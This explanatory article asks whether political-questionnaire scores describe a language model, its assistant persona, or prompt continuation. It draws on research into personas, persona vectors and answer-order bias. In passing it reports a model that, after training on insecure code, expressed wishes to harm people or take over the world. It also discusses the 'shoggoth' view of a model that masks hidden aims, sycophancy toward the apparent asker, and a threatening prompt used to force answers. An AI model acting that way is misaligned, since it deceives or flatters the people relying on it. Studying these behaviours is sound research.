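# Whether a language model holds political positions or simulates whichever persona is prompted

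## What does a political score for a language model describe?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots like ChatGPT run on one or more of these models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have given language models the same questionnaires that place people on a political scale, and the models have mostly scored left of centre. A person's score is meant to reflect opinions that the person held before the test and will still hold a week later. Researchers disagree about whether a model's score reflects anything comparable. The same model can answer as a socialist or a nationalist on request, and the polite assistant that people chat with is also a character that a company has trained the model to play. The score might therefore describe the model, that character, or just the text most likely to follow the test question.

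### How a model comes to answer a question

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers pre-train the model by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model.

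A base model continues whatever document it is given, so it has no obvious voice of its own. To predict a document well, it often has to predict the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a web forum, where a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals and writing habits, to continue a discussion. They call these simulated characters personas.

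Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model until the assistant replies the way they want, partly by training it to imitate example replies and partly by rewarding good ones. The resulting instruction-tuned model still produces one token after another, but it now writes as the default assistant unless someone asks for another character. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, stress that this character is distinct from the model that produces it, much as a character in a novel is distinct from the novelist.

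A language model usually receives other text along with the user's question. The developer, or whoever runs the service, often supplies a system prompt with instructions about the task, the tone and what to avoid. A persona instruction ("answer as a retired conservative farmer") can go there or in the user's own message. Researchers who audit models usually reach them through a programming interface, where they write their own system prompt or leave it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that wraps several models in a chat interface with content processing and web access. An audit of GPT-5 through a programming interface may therefore not fully describe how ChatGPT answers.

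### From answers to a score

To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher has to turn each item into a prompt. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) built every prompt from an introductory phrase, the test statement, the list of allowed answers and a closing request to choose one. Rozado started a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

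The scoring is simple arithmetic. Suppose a test has four statements, and code "agree" as +1 and "disagree" as −1. Agreement points left on some statements and right on others, so each statement also needs a direction: −1 if agreeing is the left-wing answer, +1 if it is the right-wing one. Multiply the two numbers for each item and average the products. With four invented items and one invented set of answers:

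| Statement | Direction | Answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state should tax large fortunes more heavily. | −1 | agree (+1) | −1 |
| Private firms run hospitals better than the state does. | +1 | disagree (−1) | −1 |
| The country should admit fewer immigrants. | +1 | agree (+1) | +1 |
| Trade unions need stronger legal protection. | −1 | agree (+1) | −1 |

The products sum to −2, and the average is −0.5: left of centre on a scale from −1 to +1.

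Published audits use more elaborate versions of the same method. Many of them use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, code those answers as −2, −1, +1 and +2 and multiply by direction, as above. The test's own website gives an economic coordinate (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10. The site does not publish its weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them almost exactly by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the results. By their reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic coordinate, 43 count towards the social one,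 and one statement about monopolies counts towards neither.

Any string of answers produces a score, including answers that have nothing to do with politics. A respondent that agreed with all four statements in the table would score exactly 0, as would one with carefully balanced views. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn that a score near the origin does not prove centrism.

### The context inside the score

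A model does not have one fixed answer to each item. It has a probability of agreeing, and that probability depends on the rest of the prompt. Write $m$ for the model, $c$ for the context, $d_i$ for the direction of item $i$, and $p_i(m,c)$ for the probability that the model agrees with item $i$ in that context. The expected answer to the item is then $2p_i(m,c)-1$, and the expected score over $n$ items is

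$$S(m,c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\bigl(2p_i(m,c)-1\bigr).$$

If the model above agreed with the four statements with probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the formula would give a score of −0.45. A single run would score −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1, most often −0.5, and the average over many runs would approach −0.45.

The context $c$ includes everything about the test except the model: the system prompt, the choice of questionnaire, the order and labels of the options, any persona instruction, the language, and whatever the prompt suggests about who is asking. A published score is the value of $S$ at one $c$, or an average over a few. The baseline is the lean measured at a $c$ that specifies neither a persona nor an asker, and most headlines about left-leaning chatbots refer to a baseline.

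Political scientists have reached much the same position. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Scaling legislators' votes is meant to recover a single underlying ideology for each legislator. The researchers argue that a model has no such ideology, only a family of response distributions, one for each combination of role, instructions and other design choices. They use "ideology" to mean a pattern in the positions a model expresses, and make no claim about beliefs.

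Language models from different developers have similar baseline political scores, and this similarity needs explaining. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test ten times to each of 26 models from more than a dozen developers. All 26 averaged left of centre on the economic axis, from −0.4 for xAI's Grok 4 to −6.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the social axis, all but one, a Cohere model, fell on the libertarian side. On SapplyValues, another online questionnaire in the same audit, Grok 4 was the only model to score right of centre economically. Still, a lean shared by models from so many competing companies is hard to attribute to chance.

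In every run of the 26-model audit, the system prompt described the task as a standardized political attitude survey for academic research and instructed the model to return only an answer code. That prompt is one value of $c$. Törnberg and Schimmel used no system prompt, which is another value, and their six models also leaned left. Four of the 26 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, got the same economic score in all ten runs. This shows that the random choice of tokens hardly affected their scores. It doesn't show how they would have scored under a different prompt, so it doesn't establish the settled conviction that such consistency would suggest in a person.

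Debevc and colleagues make this precise with a standard identity. If $C$ is the score from a single run, and the researcher draws the context at random from some set of prompts, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[C]=\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid c)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C\mid c]\bigr).$$

The first term is the spread of a model's answers when the prompt stays fixed, and the second is the spread of $S(m,c)$ as the prompt changes. Repeating one prompt ten times helps estimate only the first. To estimate the second, Debevc and colleagues varied language, wording, answer format and other features over 300 sampled combinations for each model and setting. This is an improvement, but the resulting average depends on which contexts are sampled and how they are weighted. For example, their design weights 14 languages equally, but few users divide their questions evenly among those languages.

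The questionnaire can matter as much as the prompt around it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and placed all of them left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the official summaries. One almost always refused. Most of the other eight agreed best with the parties of the centre and centre-right, although they had agreed best with the left on the questionnaire. Barmettler concedes that some of the drop in agreement with the left may come from replacing a four-point scale with a plain yes or no, but the shift toward the centre and centre-right does not depend on the size of that drop.

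### Three readings of the lean

Given that $S$ depends on both $m$ and $c$, people who cite a score can have quite different things in mind.

On the *model reading*, the score describes a tendency that the model acquired in training and that affects whatever it writes, in any role. The questionnaire is one way of bringing it out.

On the *assistant reading*, the score describes the default assistant, a character that has a political profile in roughly the way a character in a novel might. The model can produce other characters with other profiles just as easily.

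The *continuation reading* attributes the least to the model. On this reading, the score describes which answers are most likely to follow that particular prompt. A survey question with lettered options resembles many documents in the training data, and the score summarizes the answers that tend to follow in such documents. It need not reflect any political tendency that carries over to other prompts.

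Each of these accounts is consistent with a baseline of −0.5, so a single baseline is not enough to choose between them. They predict different results when a researcher changes one element of the test and holds the rest fixed.

| What the researcher changes | Model reading | Assistant reading | Continuation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and wording of the options | Little movement | Little movement, so long as the default assistant is still answering | Movement, even between versions that mean the same |
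| Persona | The score moves, but every persona is off target in the same direction | The score moves to where the persona belongs; the lean stays behind with the default assistant | The score moves, by an amount that depends on how the instruction words the persona |
| Apparent asker | Little movement | Little movement, unless post-training has made the assistant sycophantic | Movement towards the answers that usually follow such an asker |
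| Training stage (base or instruction-tuned) | Any shift in lean shows up in all personas | The lean appears or changes with post-training, mainly in the default assistant | Scores depend on the prompt at both stages |

In the persona row, a model's ability to answer as a conservative does not by itself refute the model reading, because the model could carry the same lean into every role. Suppose real conservatives average +0.6 on some test and real progressives average −0.6. If the model carries a leftward lean of 0.2 into every role, its conservatives will score +0.4 and its progressives −0.8. If only the default assistant has the lean, the two personas should score near +0.6 and −0.6, whatever the model's baseline score. A model that merely exaggerates both sides would score something like +0.8 and −0.8, which is not evidence of a lean. The test therefore requires several personas from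 different parts of the spectrum, and scores for the real people they imitate.

A score that moves with the asker, as in the asker row, counts against the model reading in its simple form but does not decide between the other two. Sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to the views a model attributes to the user, could be a trait of the default assistant, acquired because the people who rate replies during post-training like agreement. It could also result from text prediction, since people often write to others who share their views. Evidence on whether base models show the same movement, and whether it survives a change of persona, would help decide between these explanations.

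If an instruction-tuned model leans further left than its base model, that difference alone doesn't show whether post-training shifted the model in every role or only gave the assistant a left-leaning character. Comparing the two models under several personas would help to distinguish these possibilities.

These readings are compatible. Pre-training might leave a slight tilt in every role, post-training might add a larger one to the default assistant, and the test format might shift the score a little in either direction. A baseline of −0.5 could then consist of −0.1 from the model, −0.3 from the assistant and −0.1 from the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel propose a similar decomposition, in which a single-prompt score combines the model's baseline disposition, its accommodation to the user it infers, and the balance of left-wing and right-wing items in the test. They varied the asker but not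 the persona, so what they call the model's disposition could belong to the model or to its default assistant. Adding up the parts is also a simplification, because a persona may respond to an asker differently from the way the default assistant does. In that case, no fixed share of the score can be assigned to the persona or the asker.

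## What does it mean to say that a chatbot is a simulated character?

The assistant reading depends on the claim that a language model produces text by simulating characters, and that the chatbot people talk to is one of them. The best-known early statements of this claim date from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) asked what a model can learn about any one person's beliefs by imitating the millions of people who wrote its training data. Each of them writes with beliefs and aims and is mostly consistent, but they constantly contradict each other.

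### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas answered with a toy experiment based on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who includes only statements they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long and with no author label, and trained a small language model on them.

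Pooled together, the model's articles contradicted each other as badly as the encyclopedia's did. Taken one at a time, however, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an O-type author. Andreas also used a simple linear classifier to identify the author's type from the model's internal state, and halfway through an article it was right 98% of the time. That is about as well as any method could do if the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, because one O-type author in sixteen will open with five statements from the same set by chance. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, 89% of what it then produced was A-type.

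So the model had learned what each type of author believes, and it used the text so far to infer which type was writing. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole has no coherent beliefs. When the people who wrote the training data disagree, there is no reason to expect the model itself to hold a belief about any particular statement, though the authors it simulates do. If the A-type authors were socialists and the B-type authors were conservatives, the question of whether the model favours higher taxes would have no answer until some text established which type was writing.

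Real text is messier than the toy case, but Andreas describes an experiment on product reviews that comes close to it. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

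### How one sentence can flip an answer

The idea has a compact mathematical form. Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ a possible continuation, and $k$ a persona. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid k,x).$$

The term $p(k\mid x)$ is the weight of persona $k$, meaning the probability, given the text so far, that this character is speaking. The term $p(y\mid k,x)$ is the probability that this character would continue with $y$. Andreas's encyclopedia is a mixture of this kind with three personas.

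Suppose a base model is continuing a forum thread about whether to raise taxes on large fortunes, and the next commenter could plausibly be a progressive, a conservative or a libertarian. The comment begins, "I have run a family haulage firm for thirty years." Suppose also that conservatives and libertarians are each four times as likely as progressives to write that sentence. By Bayes' rule, each persona's new weight is its old weight times its chance of writing the sentence, rescaled so that the three weights sum to 1.

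| Persona | Chance of agreeing with the tax | Weight before the sentence | Relative chance of writing it | Weight after the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Libertarian | 0.1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.32 |

Before the sentence, the probability of agreement is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.1, or about 0.36. The most likely answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", and the item's expected contribution to a left-right score moves from −0.12 to +0.29, because the weights on the three personas changed while each persona's probability of agreeing stayed the same.

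Each reading of a political score attributes the lean to a different part of this equation. On the continuation reading, the weights $p(k\mid x)$ are spread over many personas and change whenever the prompt changes. On the assistant reading, one persona has nearly all the weight whenever the text looks like a chat, and that persona leans left. On the model reading, the lean is in $p(y\mid k,x)$ and is about the same for every persona $k$.

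The equation is the law of total probability, so it would hold even if $k$ were a trait of the author with no bearing on the text. The substantive claim is that the network computes something like these weights and uses them, and only experiments can establish that.

### Role play without an actor

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend using "role play" to describe chatbots, which lets people say that a character believes or wants something without ascribing the belief or desire to the software. They also note that the metaphor misleads if it suggests an actor playing a single part studied in advance. A language model is closer to a performer in improvised theatre, because it keeps a range of characters open and each new line of the conversation narrows that range. They credit this picture to janus, a pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay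 *Simulators* distinguishes the simulator (the model) from the characters it simulates.

Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot, unless it has somewhere to write the object down, gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never picked one at the start.

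Political questionnaires could work the same way. An idealised model might give equal weight to two characters, a consistent progressive and a consistent conservative. Some auditors, including Rozado, start a new conversation for every item. The model would then draw a character afresh for each answer, and its score on a 62-item test would land near the centre almost every time. If it answered all the items in one conversation, the first answer would settle which character was speaking, so half the runs would end at the far left and half at the far right. Both procedures have the same long-run average, but neither would reveal an opinion that existed before the test began.

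The models that people use are less erratic than this. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, four of the 26 models got the same economic score in all ten runs. We would expect such consistency if a single character had almost all the weight under that prompt, but not if the weight were spread evenly over opposing characters.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that when users coax a chatbot into threats or abuse, as they often have, they bring out another character rather than expose what the model is really like. On their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. The same would apply to prompts meant to make a chatbot admit its real politics. But they explicitly confine their discussion to the base model and leave open what post-training adds, while nearly all political audits test models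 after post-training.

### Post-training as a lasting change in the weights

Marks and colleagues describe a "persona selection model", in which post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that the base model can already simulate. On this view, that character's traits explain most of what the chatbot does. They don't claim the idea is original, and they cite Andreas, janus and Shanahan among its sources.

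In terms of the mixture, a sentence in a prompt changes $p(k\mid x)$ for one conversation, and post-training changes it for all of them. The strictest version of this treats every training example as a piece of evidence about who the assistant is. If training rewards reply $y_j$ to message $x_j$, the personas that were likely to give that reply gain weight and the others lose it:

$$p_{\text{after}}(k\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{before}}(k\mid x)\prod_j p(y_j\mid k,x_j).$$

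If this were right, post-training could produce a political lean without any political examples. Suppose that raters reward patient, carefully qualified replies, and that each such reply is 1.1 times as likely to come from a progressive persona as from a conservative one. (This ratio is invented and could as easily favor the conservative persona.) Twenty independent examples would multiply the odds by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. If the two personas started with equal weight, the progressive one would end up with 87% of it. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models could test whether post-training has shifted real models in this way.

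Marks and colleagues think this strict version, in which training only reweights existing characters, is somewhat too strong. One reason is that instruction-tuned models have a few internal features that their base models lack. These are under 1% of features in one study they cite, and many relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In Marks and colleagues' own version, post-training can also change the character it selects, for example by making it more knowledgeable. In the equation, this changes both the assistant's weight and its $p(y\mid k,x)$. A company could therefore give the assistant a combination of political views that few people in the training data hold.

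### What narrow training does to the rest of the character

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers train a model in one narrow habit and its behavior changes in many other ways. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues review, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then produced text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

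These results make sense if training makes the model more likely to simulate the kind of character who has the habit, but they are hard to explain if it teaches only the habit itself. Somebody who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and somebody who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. The results also depend on what the training examples imply about their author. Writing insecure code on request shows only that the assistant follows instructions, and when researchers kept the same code but changed the user's message to ask for it, the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

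These explanations are weaker because they came after the results. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so the theory could also have explained the model becoming merely sloppy. It could have explained fewer outcomes with the bird names, since it is hard to think of any other sort of person who writes that way. The altered user message is a neat control, but a model that had only learned to produce bad code when asked would give the same result.

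The theory makes a prediction about politics that researchers could test. If they train a model to take a partisan position on one issue, such as gun control, its answers on unrelated issues should move towards the views that usually accompany that position in the training data.

### Characters as directions inside the network

Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that traits such as "evil" and sycophancy correspond to directions in this space, and they named these directions persona vectors.

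As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares responses that show the trait with responses that do not. If $\bar h_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{without}}$ are the average activations for the two groups, the persona vector is

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

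Researchers can then add $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model is writing, using a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the trait or a negative $\alpha$ to suppress it. They can also use $v$ to monitor how strongly the trait is present without changing the activations.

Marks and colleagues conclude from this work that the same direction is involved whether a trait comes from a system prompt, examples in the conversation or further training, as one would expect if changing the weights through training works much as prompting does. They also conclude that the vectors break down into finer features that are active on ordinary pre-training text. The "evil" vector, for instance, contains features for insults and conspiracy theories. So a model seems to represent the assistant with the same features that it uses for people in novels and forums.

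Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, among them consultant, pirate and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The direction with the largest differences was nearly the same in all three models, and ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to sober professionals such as reviewers and analysts. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, within 0.03 on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

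They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles. Steering models away from the assistant end of this axis made them more likely to take a role literally. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally identified itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

The axis comes at least partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues fed the same texts to the base version of Gemma, they recovered nearly identical dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions processed the same role-played texts and either could have picked up the differences between those texts. In a more convincing experiment, they took the axis from instruction-tuned models, steered base models along it, and let them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions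 shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professions, and away from religious callings. The assistant therefore seems to derive from kinds of people that the base model could already simulate, and to have acquired the trait of being an AI later.

These results don't show where the assistant sits politically, because the roles differed in many ways and none of the main dimensions was recognisably left against right. The most relevant finding for political tests is that post-training, in the words of Lu and colleagues, "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. Requests for code or practical advice kept models close to that character. Emotional conversations moved them away from it, as did messages that pressed them to stop performing and reflect on their own nature. How close a model stayed depended mostly on the latest user message. An auditor who urges a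 chatbot to stop hedging and give its real opinion on abortion may therefore get the views of some other character.

Marks and colleagues caution that all evidence of this kind may be biased, because features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused features, and the theory would look better supported than it is.

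### Does anything behind the persona have preferences?

Even if the assistant is a character, the model that produces it might have preferences too. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this and say they are unsure which is right.

The shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the model is itself an agent, with aims that may be quite alien, and that it wears the assistant as a mask. It can distort the performance for its own ends, as an actor might have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. If the model had political preferences of its own, they could affect every persona, which would be the strongest version of the model reading. But its questionnaire answers would be poor evidence of those preferences, because it might choose its answers for some other purpose.

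At the other extreme, the operating-system view treats the model as a neutral engine that runs characters and has no preferences of its own about what they do. Any political preference belongs to a character. On this view, an auditor studying a chatbot's political lean should examine the assistant character, and should not expect the same lean when the model plays a different one.

The router view, which lies in between, holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a company trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The chatbot would then be deceptive although neither character ever lies. Similarly, a router could produce a political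 profile that no single character holds. If it sent tax questions to a cautious economist and immigration questions to a human-rights lawyer, the chatbot would score as economically centrist and socially liberal.

The list of views is informal, and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical response, compares it to free association about what Claude could be. Still, the list makes the experiments easier to interpret.

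When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem. It treated the words as part of a data file and added several lines of metadata, much as a base model would have done. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, because if an instruction-tuned model has aims of its own, they should show up when it is not playing the assistant.

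The coin-flip test points the other way. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a human offers two tasks and lets a coin decide between them. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to supply the human's next word rather than the assistant's. A pure predictor should have treated the coin as fair, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The bias persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50%.

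Post-training had thus affected text outside the assistant's part, which is the main reason Marks and colleagues reject the idea that instruction-tuned models are still pure predictors. They do not think it settles the dispute. A defender of the shoggoth view can say that the model has acquired the assistant's preferences as its own, and a defender of the operating-system view can reply that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, including the human with the coin. Or the model may have learned to imagine stories that turn out as the assistant would like. The unwanted task in the published example is also dangerous, and post-training makes models avoid harmful text even outside a chat, so part of the effect may be avoidance of harm rather than a preference between tasks.

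The test did not involve politics, and a preference for dice problems over poisoning does not imply a preference for one party. Researchers could easily run a political version by having a model complete an invented news report just before the winner of an election is named, then comparing its choices with those of its base model.

Leakage can make political scores look as if the model itself has a lean, but the two should affect personas differently. In the earlier example, a leftward lean in every role moved the progressive persona from −0.6 to −0.8 and the conservative one from +0.6 to +0.4. Leakage should instead pull each persona towards the default assistant's score. If that score is −0.3 and the pull covers a fifth of the distance, the conservative persona moves left to +0.42, but the progressive one moves right to −0.54. Testing a persona to the left of the assistant can therefore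 help distinguish leakage from a lean in the model.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the network. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the default assistant's choices to compute how much it favoured each task. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates this value from the model's activations, and tried the same probe on other personas. On Gemma, an "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's estimates still correlated positively with the evil persona's own preferences (+0.24). By pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, the researchers could move the chance that a persona chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

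Personas with conflicting preferences thus seem to share some of the machinery for having preferences, which is different from sharing a preference. If a single agent with its own preferences were playing every persona, we might expect probes trained on several personas to reveal a common leaning, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one. Their evidence for shared machinery is mixed on Qwen, the larger model. Steering had no comparable effect there, and a probe for the default assistant was essentially uninformative about a sadistic character added by further training. They suggest that the sharing in Gemma may partly reflect the smaller model's limited capacity.

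They also ran a small political test. They put opinions from an American survey into the model's replies, some typical of Democrats and some of Republicans, and recorded the probe's value for each. On Qwen, changing the persona instruction from a Democrat to a Republican reversed which party's opinions scored higher, as one would expect if the preference belongs to the persona. On Gemma, the gap between the two sets of opinions was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican. Either a leftward preference in every persona or a poor imitation of Republicans could produce this pattern. The test shows how the network represented the opinions, but because the researchers supplied them, it can't show which opinions the model would have produced itself.

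## Can the wording and format of a test produce a political score by themselves?

The continuation reading holds that a political score only describes what tends to follow a particular prompt. If so, the score should change when a researcher reorders the answers or rewords the question without altering its meaning. Several groups have made such changes, and the results depend heavily on the model.

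### A score from answer order alone

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its place or label in the list rather than its content. Suppose a test has ten statements, and agreeing is the left-wing answer to seven of them and the right-wing answer to three. A model that always picks the first option will score (−7 + 3)/10 = −0.4 if "agree" comes first, which looks like a moderate left-wing lean. If the researcher lists "disagree" first, the same model scores +0.4. On a test with five statements of each kind, it would score 0 in either order and look like a centrist.

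The Political Compass Test has balanced economic statements but unbalanced social ones. In the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues recovered, agreeing moves the score left on nine of the 18 economic statements and right on the other nine. On the 43 social statements, agreeing moves the score in one direction on 31 and in the other on 12. They calculate that a model that always chose the first option in the usual order would score about 0 on the economic axis and about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis, where the maximum is 10.

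Researchers can remove the effect of answer order by averaging over different orders. Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.9 when "agree" comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so the statement's content produces a slight tilt towards agreement, and the order moves the probability by 0.3 in either direction. A study that used only one order would report either strong agreement or fairly strong disagreement.

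Some models' answers reflect almost nothing but position bias. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave American survey questions to the base version of Mistral Nemo, it chose the first option for every item, whether that was "support" or "oppose". They dropped the model from their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models.

A fixed preference for one word is harder to remove. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models a Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions and had them predict the same politician's answer to one more. The base version of OLMo, a small open model, made 1,222 predictions across seven target questions and many politicians, and all of them were "no". The instruction-tuned version predicted "yes" only 66 times. Reordering the options would not correct a preference for the word "no", but reversing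 the statements would expose it, because the model would answer "no" to both a tax rise and its opposite. OLMo's base model gave some other answers when the prompt contained fewer examples, so even this preference depended on the context.

These are extreme cases. The other three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) usually gave the same answer in both orders, with agreement above 0.85. Instruction-tuned models can also show position bias. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, favoured options near the end of the list. Reversing the answer scale moved its average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

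### What is left after shuffling the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) ran the broadest test of answer order in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau demographic survey, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letters A, B, C and so on, rather than collecting written answers, and then repeated each question with the answers in different orders.

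For a question with $k$ options, an unbiased model would choose the letter A with probability $1/k$, averaged over all orders of the options. Every model departed substantially from this, especially the smallest ones. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. Models still favoured A when the researchers moved it away from the top of the list, so the letter mattered as well as the position. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

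To see what remained, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different orders and measured how evenly the probability was spread, using normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j .$$

Here $p_j$ is the average probability of answer $j$. $H$ is 1 if all the answers are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. A 95–5 split between two answers gives about 0.29. For base models, $H$ was close to 1 on every question. Most people answer "no" when asked if they gave birth in the past year, but base models gave "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability.

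On a political test, a model with this pattern would agree with each statement half the time when the answer order is shuffled, and so score 0. Any lean it showed under a single order would be an artefact of the format. But an even split after shuffling does not show that the model is undecided, because a model that consistently picks A would produce the same split.

Most of these questions were about things like sex, income and health insurance, for which a language model has no true answer, so the researchers extended the work to opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that the opinions of base models most resembled those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these were the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers to that study's survey were spread most evenly. A model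 that answered at random would resemble the same groups, and a researcher might conclude that it was politically moderate.

Instruction-tuned models behaved differently after shuffling. The entropy of their answers varied much more from question to question, so the content was affecting their answers. But they still matched the population poorly. Even GPT-4 came closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

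### Forced answers and reworded questions

A chatbot often gives none of the permitted answers to a political question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models, and found that ten had instructed the models to choose one of the four answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, they removed that instruction and tested ten instruction-tuned models. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to give one about a quarter of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both sides.

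The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers, and the Llama 2 models answered less often when the prompt included the threats. Comparing political scores across such models is difficult because the instruction needed to get a score from one model may stop another from answering.

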